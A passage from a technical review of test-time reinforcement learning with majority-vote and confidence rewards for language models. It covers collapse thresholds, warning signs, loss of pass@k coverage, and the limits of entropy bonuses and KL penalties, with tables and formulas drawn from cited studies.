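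Repetition alone can't explain this, because the model made 600 passes over the smallest subset and little more than one over the largest. He and colleagues propose that training on a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the model learns isolated facts about particular problems and otherwise changes little. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

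In a comparison of whole data sets, the larger ones again showed clearer signs of collapse. This is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because one pass through 56,000 problems takes seven times as many training steps as one pass through 8,000.

The most extreme test used 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of 64 sampled responses. Training used eight rollouts per problem. One or two votes were right at a few early steps, but after 100 steps every vote was wrong and agreement kept rising. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved.

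Training on wrong answers can therefore improve performance on other questions. The model did not learn to solve the problems it was training on, but unrelated errors may have cancelled, as in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, or the model may have learned to format its answers better, which this experiment didn't measure.

A related experiment by He and colleagues is less convincing. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. The highest-scoring rollout was usually wrong, but the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Training directly on those two problems had also corrected the answers, however, so extra confidence was already known to help on them.

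### Why full agreement stops training

Shafayat and colleagues applied SRT to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon reached nearly full agreement, and its accuracy levelled off without collapsing. When all the answers in a group agree, their advantages are zero under RLOO, as under GRPO. Once this happens on all 30 problems, the majority reward produces no gradient, whether the answers are right or wrong.

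On a large training set, training continues after the model's answers agree on one batch, because the next batch brings problems on which the model is still undecided, and training on those can change its answers to the others. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and on DAPO-17k with the same batch size, they saw the same contrast. Accuracy rose and then levelled off with the small set, but rose and then fell with the large one. Even when accuracy levels off, the model may still lose coverage.

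Training on a large set of problems doesn't always lead to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and trained on it for three passes, which took as many steps as one pass through the full set. Accuracy didn't collapse and reached about the level of ground-truth training on all of DAPO. They chose the easy problems either by the starting model's accuracy, which requires the correct answers, or by how many of its answers agreed with the majority, which doesn't. Both methods worked, and the same subsets also worked for Qwen3-14B-Base.

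On the easy third, agreement quickly rose to about 90% and stayed there. Shafayat and colleagues think this left little signal to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation if agreement was similar on every problem, because a group of 32 answers would then be unanimous only about 3% of the time. The explanation is more plausible if most problems had reached full agreement and a few remained undecided. Shafayat and colleagues add that longer training could still lead to collapse.

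### A threshold in the number of problems

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory that connects the effects of size and difficulty. It assumes *N* problems with two possible answers each, and three rollouts per problem. The log-odds *z*ᵢ of one of the answers to problem *i* depend on a parameter specific to that problem and on a parameter common to all. The log-odds then change at the rate

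$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,\qquad F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where *p* is the answer's probability, η is the step size, λ is the strength of the common parameter, and ⟨*F*⟩ is the average of *F* over all problems. The left-hand term is ordinary sharpening. It slows down as *N* grows, because each problem comes up less often. The other term is a push that all problems share, and its strength doesn't depend on *N*.

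At the start, half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", so the shared pushes cancel. Suppose chance then moves every problem slightly towards "yes". If the problems are still undecided, with the favoured answer's probability below 0.79, those leaning "yes" now sharpen faster and those leaning "no" sharpen more slowly, so the pushes no longer cancel and the imbalance grows. If the probability is already above 0.79, the imbalance shrinks.

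Training is thus a race. Either each problem becomes confident in its own answer, or the shared push first carries all of them to the same one. The shared push wins if *N* exceeds roughly

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}$$

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, *a* is the initial confidence in log-odds, and *F*\* is the largest value of *F*. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²*N* ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)] reached about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the threshold is about 500 problems if the favoured answers start at 62% and about 4,500 if they start at 73%. Above 79%, the basic model never collapses.

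Ding's formula fits the stable runs on few problems and those on easy ones. It can't predict the threshold of a real language model, whose λ is unknown and whose problems have many possible answers. It predicts that larger groups shouldn't widen the unstable range, whereas He and colleagues found that larger groups hasten collapse. Both can be true, since the formula concerns whether a collapse happens and not how soon.

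Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse also increased with the number of problems and the starting model's entropy.

### Does high starting entropy help?

Zhang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about entropy from their work on confidence rewards. They argue that a model needs high token entropy at the start in order to benefit. To test this, they blended the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version:

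$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}+(1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained each blend with self-certainty as the reward.

| Share of instruction-tuned model, *r* | Starting token entropy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
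| 1 | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The pattern is clear, but blending changes more than entropy. An instruction-tuned model already formats its answers well, so blends containing more of that model may have had less left to learn. The result also changes between entropies of 0.489 and 0.436, a small difference compared with the full range.

He et al. call entropy a consequence of sharpening and say it can't predict how well a model will train. In their comparison of four models, the two base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts, yet had lower reward accuracy and collapsed sooner. This result is consistent with Ding's theory, in which less confident models need fewer training problems to collapse.

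The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model gains, while He and colleagues mainly measured how long it trains before collapsing. A base model could gain quickly and still collapse early. The teams also used different rewards, one based on self-certainty and the other on a majority vote.

According to He and colleagues, the deciding factor is whether a model's confident answers tend to be correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its most likely response was correct. That response went from wrong to right on two others and from right to wrong on one. The outcome mostly matched whether the highest-scoring rollout was correct during training.

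How well a model's confidence matches its correctness explains collapse better than entropy alone, because a model can be confident and wrong. But the match is harder to use for predicting collapse, because checking it requires known correct answers and it can change during training.

### Warning signs that need correct answers

The most dependable warning is a fall in accuracy on a small labelled set. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped the SRT run when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on all the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the model was close to its best on those too, and any of the sets would have worked. Early stopping therefore takes little work where someone can answer a few hundred questions, but this method doesn't help with problems that nobody can solve.

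Reward accuracy also requires an answer key for the training problems. It can be high while the model is still mostly wrong because of lucky hits, in which a wrong answer correctly earns no reward because it differs from the wrong answer chosen by the vote. If six of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, one is right and one has a different wrong answer, reward accuracy is 1/8. If all eight had different wrong answers and the program broke the tie at random, it would be 7/8. A falling value therefore shows that the model is settling on wrong answers, not just that it makes mistakes.

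### Warning signs that don't

The majority reward and the KL divergence require no labels, but in the SRT run both jumped only as accuracy fell, too late to give warning. The majority reward also rose close to 1 in the harmless run on 30 problems. KL can fail to show a collapse at all, as in the run of Ye and colleagues. Token entropy is no more dependable, since it fell in the runs of He and colleagues and rose in the SRT run.

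A more direct sign of constant-answer collapse is the same final answer appearing on many different problems. In a batch of 64 MATH problems, 1 should be the correct answer to only one or two. If 1 won the vote on 15, something would almost certainly be wrong. Counting the winning answers takes almost no extra computation, because the program already extracts them. The count would also detect collapse in the run where KL did not. Neither He and colleagues nor Shafayat and colleagues tested a stopping rule based on this count.

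Flip rates measure how often a model's answers to individual questions change during training. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use them to detect an early period in which the correct answer survives only as a minority. After that period, a wrong majority is nearly irreversible, according to the summary by Hwang and colleagues. Detecting this period is potentially more useful than detecting the collapse itself, because the correct answer can still be recovered.

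Two other methods can be used before training begins. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts of the winning answers to direct labels to questions whose outcome is still uncertain. Ding estimates the risk that a whole run will collapse using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how updates on one problem affect others. In the small Transformer, the estimates ranked runs by risk but underestimated that risk. As yes-or-no forecasts, they were no more accurate than always predicting a collapse. One reason is that the kernel changes during training, which weakens an initial protective effect.

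None of these label-free signs can distinguish a model that gets every question right from one that settles on a different wrong answer to each.

### Collapse as a test of a base model

He et al. also compare base models by how long they take to collapse. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under a majority reward. They reason that a model lasts longer if its confident answers tend to be right, and that such a model should also gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

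In a test of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of ground-truth training. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 before training. Using a mini-batch size of 1 saves time by hastening collapse, and it leaves the ranking of the models much the same. With this setting, the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps before collapsing. This took an estimated 5.6 times fewer tokens than ground-truth training of all seven.

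The evidence is promising but limited. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the seven models form two clusters, one below 25 steps and one above 110. Much of the correlation could come from the gap between the clusters, which would make the measure less useful for choosing between similar models.

The 1% threshold is also strict, since nearly every rollout has to give the same wrong answer before a model reaches it. A model that always answered 1 on the MATH problems would be right on about 2.4% of them, so its average reward accuracy would stay above the threshold even though it had collapsed completely.

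Measuring the indicator requires ground-truth labels, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. The training uses only votes, but reward accuracy, as they define it, compares each majority reward with the reward from a known answer. A fully label-free version would have to replace reward accuracy with something like the share of problems that receive the same answer, and they didn't test whether that would rank models equally well. Where some answers are available, a labelled sample of the training problems would probably be enough to estimate reward accuracy.

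## Do trained models lose correct answers they could once find?

A model can avoid collapse and keep its gains in average accuracy during training, yet stop finding correct answers that it used to find occasionally. This loss barely lowers average accuracy, because a correct answer that appears in one response out of ten adds little to the average. It lowers pass@k much more, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any one of k responses is correct.

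### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

If a model solves a problem in 10% of its responses, its pass@16 on that problem is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{16}=0.81$$

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and training makes it settle on a wrong answer, pass@1 falls by 0.10 and pass@16 falls by 0.81. If training raises the success rate on another problem from 60% to 100%, pass@1 rises by 0.40 but pass@16 barely changes, because it was already above 0.999.

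In the table below, a majority reward has fully sharpened a model's answers to five problems. Before training, the correct answer was the most common one only on problems 1 and 2.

| Problem | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
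| Average | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The trained model scores higher than the untrained model with one or two attempts per problem but lower with three or more, because the untrained model's average rises from 0.35 at *k* = 2 to 0.43 at *k* = 3.

Small changes in success rate produce the same trade. Near a success rate of 10%, each extra percentage point adds about 3.3 points to pass@16, while near 60% it adds almost nothing. A model that gains a point on an easy problem and loses a point on a hard one therefore keeps the same pass@1 but has a lower pass@16.

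Pass@16 can also fall sharply when the model still produces the correct answer, but less often. If the success rate falls from 10% to 2%, pass@16 falls from 0.81 to 0.28, although 256 attempts would still find the answer more than 99% of the time. A fall at a single value of *k* therefore doesn't show whether the answer is gone or just rarer.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this tradeoff for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It models training as a shift of probability among solution strategies that many problems share. When different strategies suit different problems, every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If success rates fall on the hardest problems, the base model's pass@*k* overtakes the trained model's at some value of *k*. The proof applies less to a model that learns which strategy suits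 which problem, since that model can use one strategy without giving up another.

### What majority training did to pass@16

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, propose a way to keep a model's solutions varied and also measure what TTRL does without it. They trained two models on each of three sets of problems and sampled 32 responses to every test question. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in per cent.

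| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | TTRL on MATH training set | TTRL on MATH-500 | TTRL on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 47.6 / 72.0 | 43.6 / 65.8 |
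| Qwen3-4B-Base | GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 | 36.2 / 75.9 | 35.1 / 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 63.6 / 91.5 | 81.1 / 91.1 | 85.7 / 91.9 | 76.8 / 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 12.0 / 39.4 | 16.7 / 37.6 | 17.7 / 40.1 | 20.0 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 15.6 / 35.9 | 16.5 / 34.3 | 11.4 / 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AMC | 38.7 / 77.6 | 53.6 / 74.0 | 51.1 / 79.1 | 49.5 / 69.1 |
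| Qwen3-8B-Base | GPQA | 34.9 / 88.0 | 38.1 / 77.1 | 43.5 / 84.0 | 38.3 / 74.7 |

Across the 30 combinations of model, training set and benchmark, pass@1 rose in 28 and pass@16 fell in 24. On average, pass@1 gained 6.7 points and pass@16 lost 5.2.

The clearest case is the smaller model trained and tested on AIME 2024, whose pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 16.7% while its pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. Pass@16 equals pass@1 on a problem only if the model solves it every time or never. Since the two averages are equal, the trained model always solved about five of the 30 problems and never solved the other 25. Before training, it would have solved nearly ten with 16 attempts at each problem. The larger model's count with 16 attempts at each problem also fell, from nearly twelve to six.

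Zhou and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 but tested at 0.6, which makes rare answers even rarer. A few of the lost answers might reappear at a higher temperature. But they also tested the untrained models at 0.6, and those models still gave varied answers.

These results complicate the advice that small test sets are a safe use of majority rewards. That advice, from He and colleagues, was based on runs in which average accuracy rose and then levelled off. Average accuracy also rose in the AIME 2024 runs here, but the models lost about half of their coverage of those problems. Some loss of coverage is unavoidable when a small-set run reaches full agreement. A model that gives one fixed answer to each problem has the same pass@k at every *k*, so it covers only the problems where that answer is right.

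Pass@16 also fell on problems outside the training set. After training on AIME 2024, it fell on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 18.5% for the smaller model and from 30.8% to 25.4% for the larger one. Averaged over both models and all five benchmarks, training on AIME 2024 lowered pass@16 by 10.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the MATH training set and 2.2 for MATH-500. The difficulty of AIME problems is a more likely reason than dataset size alone, since MATH-500 is much smaller than the MATH training set and did slightly less harm. The correct answer to an AIME problem is usually in the minority at the start, so the majority reward penalises it.

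Coverage didn't always fall. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.1 points of pass@16 on AIME 2025 after training on the MATH training set and 3.5 points after training on MATH-500. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so these gains amount to about one and a half problems and one problem. After training on MATH-500, the model also held or improved its pass@16 on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC. Zhou and colleagues also trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on AIME 2024 for 30 steps, and its pass@16 on those problems rose from 80.8% to 86.2%. A stronger model's majority answer is correct more often, so it has fewer correct minority answers to lose, but 30 steps may also have been too few for the losses to appear.

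The losses also occur outside the Qwen3 family. After TTRL on MATH-500, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, a Llama-based model, had higher pass@1 but lower pass@16 on all five benchmarks.

Some of the fall on GPQA may be harmless. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would reach a pass@16 of 99%. A model's pass@16 can therefore fall when it stops guessing, even if it knows as much as before. He and colleagues point out the same weakness of pass@k on multiple-choice tests.

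A confidence reward did less damage than TTRL in the one direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training set with EM-RL's token-entropy reward, and its pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 31.3%, compared with 32.4% for the untrained model and 23.2% with TTRL. On MATH-500, pass@16 rose by a point. This doesn't make confidence rewards safe, given how their longer runs ended, and the comparison's shared settings may not have suited every method equally.

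### Beating the old vote

A different comparison seems to show a gain. Zuo and colleagues found that a single response after training was more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote over 64 responses. He and colleagues extended the vote to 1,024 responses, beyond which more responses hardly change the result. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Untrained, vote over 2 | Untrained, vote over 32 | Untrained, vote over 1,024 | After TTRL, single response |
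|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.1 | 38.4 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.2 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 68.1 |

He and colleagues say the benchmark was AIME 2024, but it was probably AMC. Zuo and colleagues report exactly the same two scores after training for AMC, but 15.8% and 40.2% for AIME 2024. The results of voting over two responses also suggest AMC. If a program breaks ties at random, a vote over two responses has the same average accuracy as a single response. The untrained models' single responses were right 28.6% and 35.6% of the time on AMC, but only 7.7% and 12.9% on AIME 2024.

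Whichever benchmark it was, the trained models clearly did more than copy the old majority. He and colleagues conclude that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems than the base model can. That doesn't follow, because maj@1024 counts only the problems where the correct answer is the most common one. It leaves out those where the correct answer appears but loses the vote, which are the problems where coverage is at risk. A test of the claim would compare the trained model with the base model's pass@1024.

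The five problems from the first table show how a trained model can beat the untrained model's vote and still lose coverage. The untrained model's vote is right on problems 1 and 2, an accuracy of 0.40 however many responses it uses. Suppose training also makes the correct answer to problem 3 overtake the wrong one and become fixed. The trained model then solves three of the five problems with a single response, an accuracy of 0.60, which is 20 points above the vote. Its pass@16 is also 0.60, below the untrained model's 0.67, because it can no longer solve problem 4. The untrained model could already solve problem 3, with an 81% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

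Such reversals do happen, even though a majority reward on a single problem favours the answer that was most common at the start. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tracked 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems while Qwen3-4B-Base trained on other problems. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority training, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the correct majorities turned wrong. The corrections must have come from updates on the other problems that the model trained on.

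The models that beat the old vote, by contrast, had trained repeatedly on the test problems themselves. Their scores show what TTRL can do for a fixed list of questions, the setting where Zhou and colleagues found the largest losses of coverage. Part of the improvement may also come from learning to finish responses rather than from better mathematics, since a model that often runs out of space or fails to mark its answer can gain a lot that way. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624.

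### Training on correct answers loses coverage too

Ground-truth rewards don't penalise a correct answer for being rare, yet models trained with them also lose coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with their base models. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model had the higher pass@*k* at small *k*, but the base model overtook it when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. For a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

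With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Most of the base model's rare successes therefore came from sound reasoning, though the samples are small. Results were similar on programming tests, which a guess almost never passes.

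Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no fundamentally new ones. Later work supports the first claim more firmly than the second. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), trained models in six comparisons still solved about 93% to 99% of the questions their base models could solve, but they lost more questions than they gained. On a leg-counting puzzle, a model given prolonged reinforcement learning solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

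But more efficient search can't explain some gains. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model to navigate mazes. The base model solved none of the harder mazes even with 512 attempts, and after training it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns. A success rate of one in a thousand would have given the base model a pass@512 of about 40%, so its true rate must have been far lower.

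*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that, within a single run, some problems the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable as training went on. The net change hides these gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This suggests that much of the loss comes from continued training on problems the model can already solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also argues that training both shrinks and expands the range of problems a model can solve, and attributes these effects to two stages in how training redistributes probability.

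*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the fact that rewarding correct answers can make them rarer to limited sampling, which can lead a model to commit to the wrong kind of solution before it has sampled enough of the right kind. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 66% chance of containing no correct answer, compared with 19% for a group of 32. When a group contains none, a ground-truth reward gives no signal from that problem, and updates from other problems may make its correct answer more or less likely.

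A majority reward does worse on such a problem, because it usually strengthens the most common wrong answer whether or not the group includes a correct one. Sampling more rollouts makes a ground-truth reward more likely to reinforce a rare correct answer, but under a majority reward it makes the wrong answer win more reliably. A consensus reward should therefore cause the loss of correct answers seen in reinforcement learning generally, plus a further loss on problems where the majority is wrong.

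### Both rewards on one model

The published figures are only limited evidence that the second part is large, because they come from studies that used different models, training problems and response limits. Majority training left Qwen3-4B-Base behind its untrained version at *k* = 16, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base model usually overtook the trained one only at a larger *k*. Experiments that change only the reward are more informative.

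*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on identical prompts, using two random seeds per reward. On the 134 hard MATH-500 problems after ten steps, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Ground-truth reward | Majority reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single-response accuracy | 0.344 | 0.320 |
| Maj@64 | 0.590 | 0.541 |
| Pass@64 | 0.855 | 0.862 |

Coverage was practically equal. The correct answer won the vote more often with the ground-truth reward, but the difference was smaller than the spread between seeds. This suggests that, early in training, the majority reward reduces coverage no more than correct labels do. But ten steps is very early, and most majorities that will eventually become fixed can still change at that point.

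In a longer experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the majority reward produced lower accuracy on hard problems than the reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH training set with each reward. On the easy problems of GSM8K, single-response accuracy was 82.0% with the correct-answer reward and 81.1% with the majority reward. On AIME 2024, it was 6.9% and 2.1%, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model. Qwen2.5-7B also scored nearly the same on GSM8K with either reward, but on AIME 2024 it scored 18.3% with the correct-answer reward and 11.3% with the majority reward. These scores measure average accuracy rather than coverage, but the majority reward also left the smaller model with one dominant answer per problem, so extra attempts would probably find very few additional correct answers.

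Zhou and colleagues provide an indirect measure of this loss. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training set and added the same changes for preserving variety to both ground-truth training and TTRL. The changes raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 12.7 points over plain ground-truth training and by 24.4 points over plain TTRL. If these gains come mostly from restoring correct answers that plain training loses, TTRL's loss on this benchmark is about twice that of ground-truth training. This estimate is rough at best, because the changes also raised pass@1 and so did more than restore lost answers.

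Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning in general accounts for most of the loss of correct answers early in training, and that rewarding consensus adds to the loss later, mainly on problems where the majority answer is wrong. How much it adds is still uncertain.

### When lost coverage matters

For most everyday questions, users take the first response, so they gain from the rise in pass@1 and lose nothing when pass@16 falls. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to study what a model can do, not to measure its practical value.

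The loss matters most when there is a way to check the answers. A programmer with a test suite can run 100 candidate programs and keep one that passes, and a proof checker makes the same approach possible for proofs. In the five-problem example, someone with a checker and 16 attempts would be better off with the untrained model. It is therefore worth keeping the original weights, so that some of the attempts can come from the untrained model.

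Without a checker, the usual way to use extra responses is to vote, and majority training removes much of the benefit of voting afterwards. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 20 steps of majority training raised the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, but raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 responses by only 2.6. Training with correct answers raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points. Majority training therefore mostly saves the computation needed for voting, which is a real advantage if the model will answer many questions, but is of little use to someone already willing to generate 64 responses per question.

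Lost coverage also limits later training. Suppose a developer obtains correct answers after a round of majority training and continues with a ground-truth reward. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight rollouts will include a correct one. If the first round has reduced the success rate to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will include one, so the model will almost never be rewarded for solving that problem.

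A correct answer also can't win a later vote if it doesn't appear in any of the sampled responses. Zhou and colleagues found that, among problems with a wrong majority answer, the share with at least one correct response fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over 180 steps of TTRL on MATH-500. Part of this fall may come from the way they count, because problems leave the group when training corrects their majority answer, and the ones that remain are harder. Pass@16 on MATH-500 also hardly changed in this analysis, from 88.3% to 88.0%, although the main results put it at 83.2% after training on the same problems. On AIME 2025, the accuracy of the vote improved early in training and then stayed almost flat, which hints that training was running out of wrong majorities it could correct. Later rounds were therefore learning from labels that were hardly better than the earlier ones.

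## Can entropy bonuses and KL penalties prevent collapse?

Reinforcement learning has two standard ways to keep a model's outputs from losing too much variety. An entropy bonus adds a reward for variety to the training objective, and a KL penalty subtracts an amount that grows as the model moves away from a reference model. Either can keep the majority answer's probability below 1 if it is strong enough and applies to the answers, but the versions in common use are too weak or apply to something else. Neither method moves probability towards the correct answer.

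### An entropy bonus on the answers

Suppose the objective for one question includes the answer entropy, with weight *w*:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a) + w\,H(p)$$

The best distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*(*a*)/*w*). With the majority reward and *n* possible answers, the leading answer's share is

$$p^*=\frac{e^{1/w}}{e^{1/w}+n-1}$$

and the other answers split the rest equally. With ten possible answers, this gives:

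| Weight *w* | Leading answer | Each other answer | Pass@16 if another answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.085 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.061 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.5 keeps a correct minority answer common enough to turn up in 16 attempts. But it also means the model gives the leading answer in fewer than half of its responses, even when that answer is correct. All the other answers end up with equal shares, so a correct answer that began at 20% becomes no more common than an absurd one that began at 0.1%. The bonus works the same way whether or not the leading answer is correct, so it doesn't stop a wrong answer from staying in the lead.

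The right weight depends on the number of possible answers, which a math problem doesn't specify. With 1,000 possible answers instead of ten, a weight of 0.2 would leave the leader with only 13%. Keeping it at 94% would require a weight of about 0.10.

GRPO weakens the entropy bonus by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When a share *v* of a very large group agrees, this widens the gap between the majority reward and the others from 1 to 1/√(*v*(1 − *v*)), which is at least 2 and grows with agreement. If the bonus is a separate term in the loss, a weight of 0.5 no longer holds the leading answer's share at 0.45 in the ten-answer case, and the share climbs towards 1. Only a weight above about 0.7 can prevent this.

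The entropy bonus works differently with the reward log *p*(*a*), whose average is the negative of the answer entropy *H*. With a bonus of weight *w*, the whole objective is −(1 − *w*)*H*, so no weight gives a stable compromise between collapse and random guessing. Below *w* = 1, the bonus only rescales the objective, and the best distribution still puts all the probability on one answer. Above *w* = 1, the best distribution is uniform.

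### The usual bonus acts on tokens

An entropy bonus usually rewards token entropy. For example, the bonus built into the training library verl, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses as a baseline, averages entropy over tokens. A model can earn this bonus even if its answers never vary.

In a 100-token solution, an even choice between "subtract" and "add" that decides the answer contributes 0.007 nats to the average token entropy. Ten even choices between "so" and "thus" contribute 0.069 nats, and a single token drawn at random from 10,000 contributes 0.092 nats. The entropy bonus is therefore about 13 times as large for one meaningless token as for the choice that decides the answer. Varying the answer also lowers the majority reward, while the random token does not affect it, so a model that maximises the reward and the bonus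 together would write varied text before a fixed answer. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model did much the same without any bonus.

*ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that an entropy term in the loss either has little effect or makes entropy explode. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, describes one in which entropy stayed high but undirected while accuracy zigzagged. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* includes an adaptive version as one of its baselines, which adjusts the term's weight to keep entropy above a threshold. One of the thresholds was 0.3657, the model's entropy before training. The adaptive version removes the need to guess the weight, but it still can't distinguish varied answers from varied wording.

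### What a KL penalty can hold back

An entropy bonus on answers is a KL penalty with the uniform distribution as its reference. The usual KL penalty uses the starting model as its reference, so it preserves the relative probabilities of the losing answers instead of making them equal.

He and colleagues tried a KL penalty of weight β = 0.005, which is so weak that rewarding the majority answer can multiply its odds by *e*^(1/β) = *e*^200, or about 7 × 10^86. Raising an answer's probability from 50% to 100% produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats, so the penalty subtracts 0.0035 from the objective while the average reward rises by 0.5.

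The results matched this calculation. The penalty brought small early gains but made training more variable, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Among the confidence rewards, it prevented collapse only with self-certainty, which was already the most stable. He and colleagues suggest that training oscillates between the reward and the penalty, and that penalties designed for fixed rewards can't stabilise rewards that change with the model. But with a fixed reference, the limit on the odds applies whichever answer wins the vote. A coefficient of 0.005 is too small to test whether a strong penalty would work.

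The KL penalty in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is also weak by this measure. Its coefficient of 0.04 still allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 72 billion. The method also adds an imaginary rollout with a reward of zero to unanimous groups. In a group of three, this gives each real rollout an advantage of +0.58 instead of zero, so training keeps reinforcing an answer after all the rollouts agree on it.

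Keeping an answer that starts at 50% from rising above 90% requires a KL penalty with β = 0.455, which is 91 times the value in the experiment. A penalty this strong would restrain correct answers just as much. If the most common answer were correct and started at 20%, it could reach only 69%. The penalty also covers the whole response, so it would slow useful changes to the reasoning and format.

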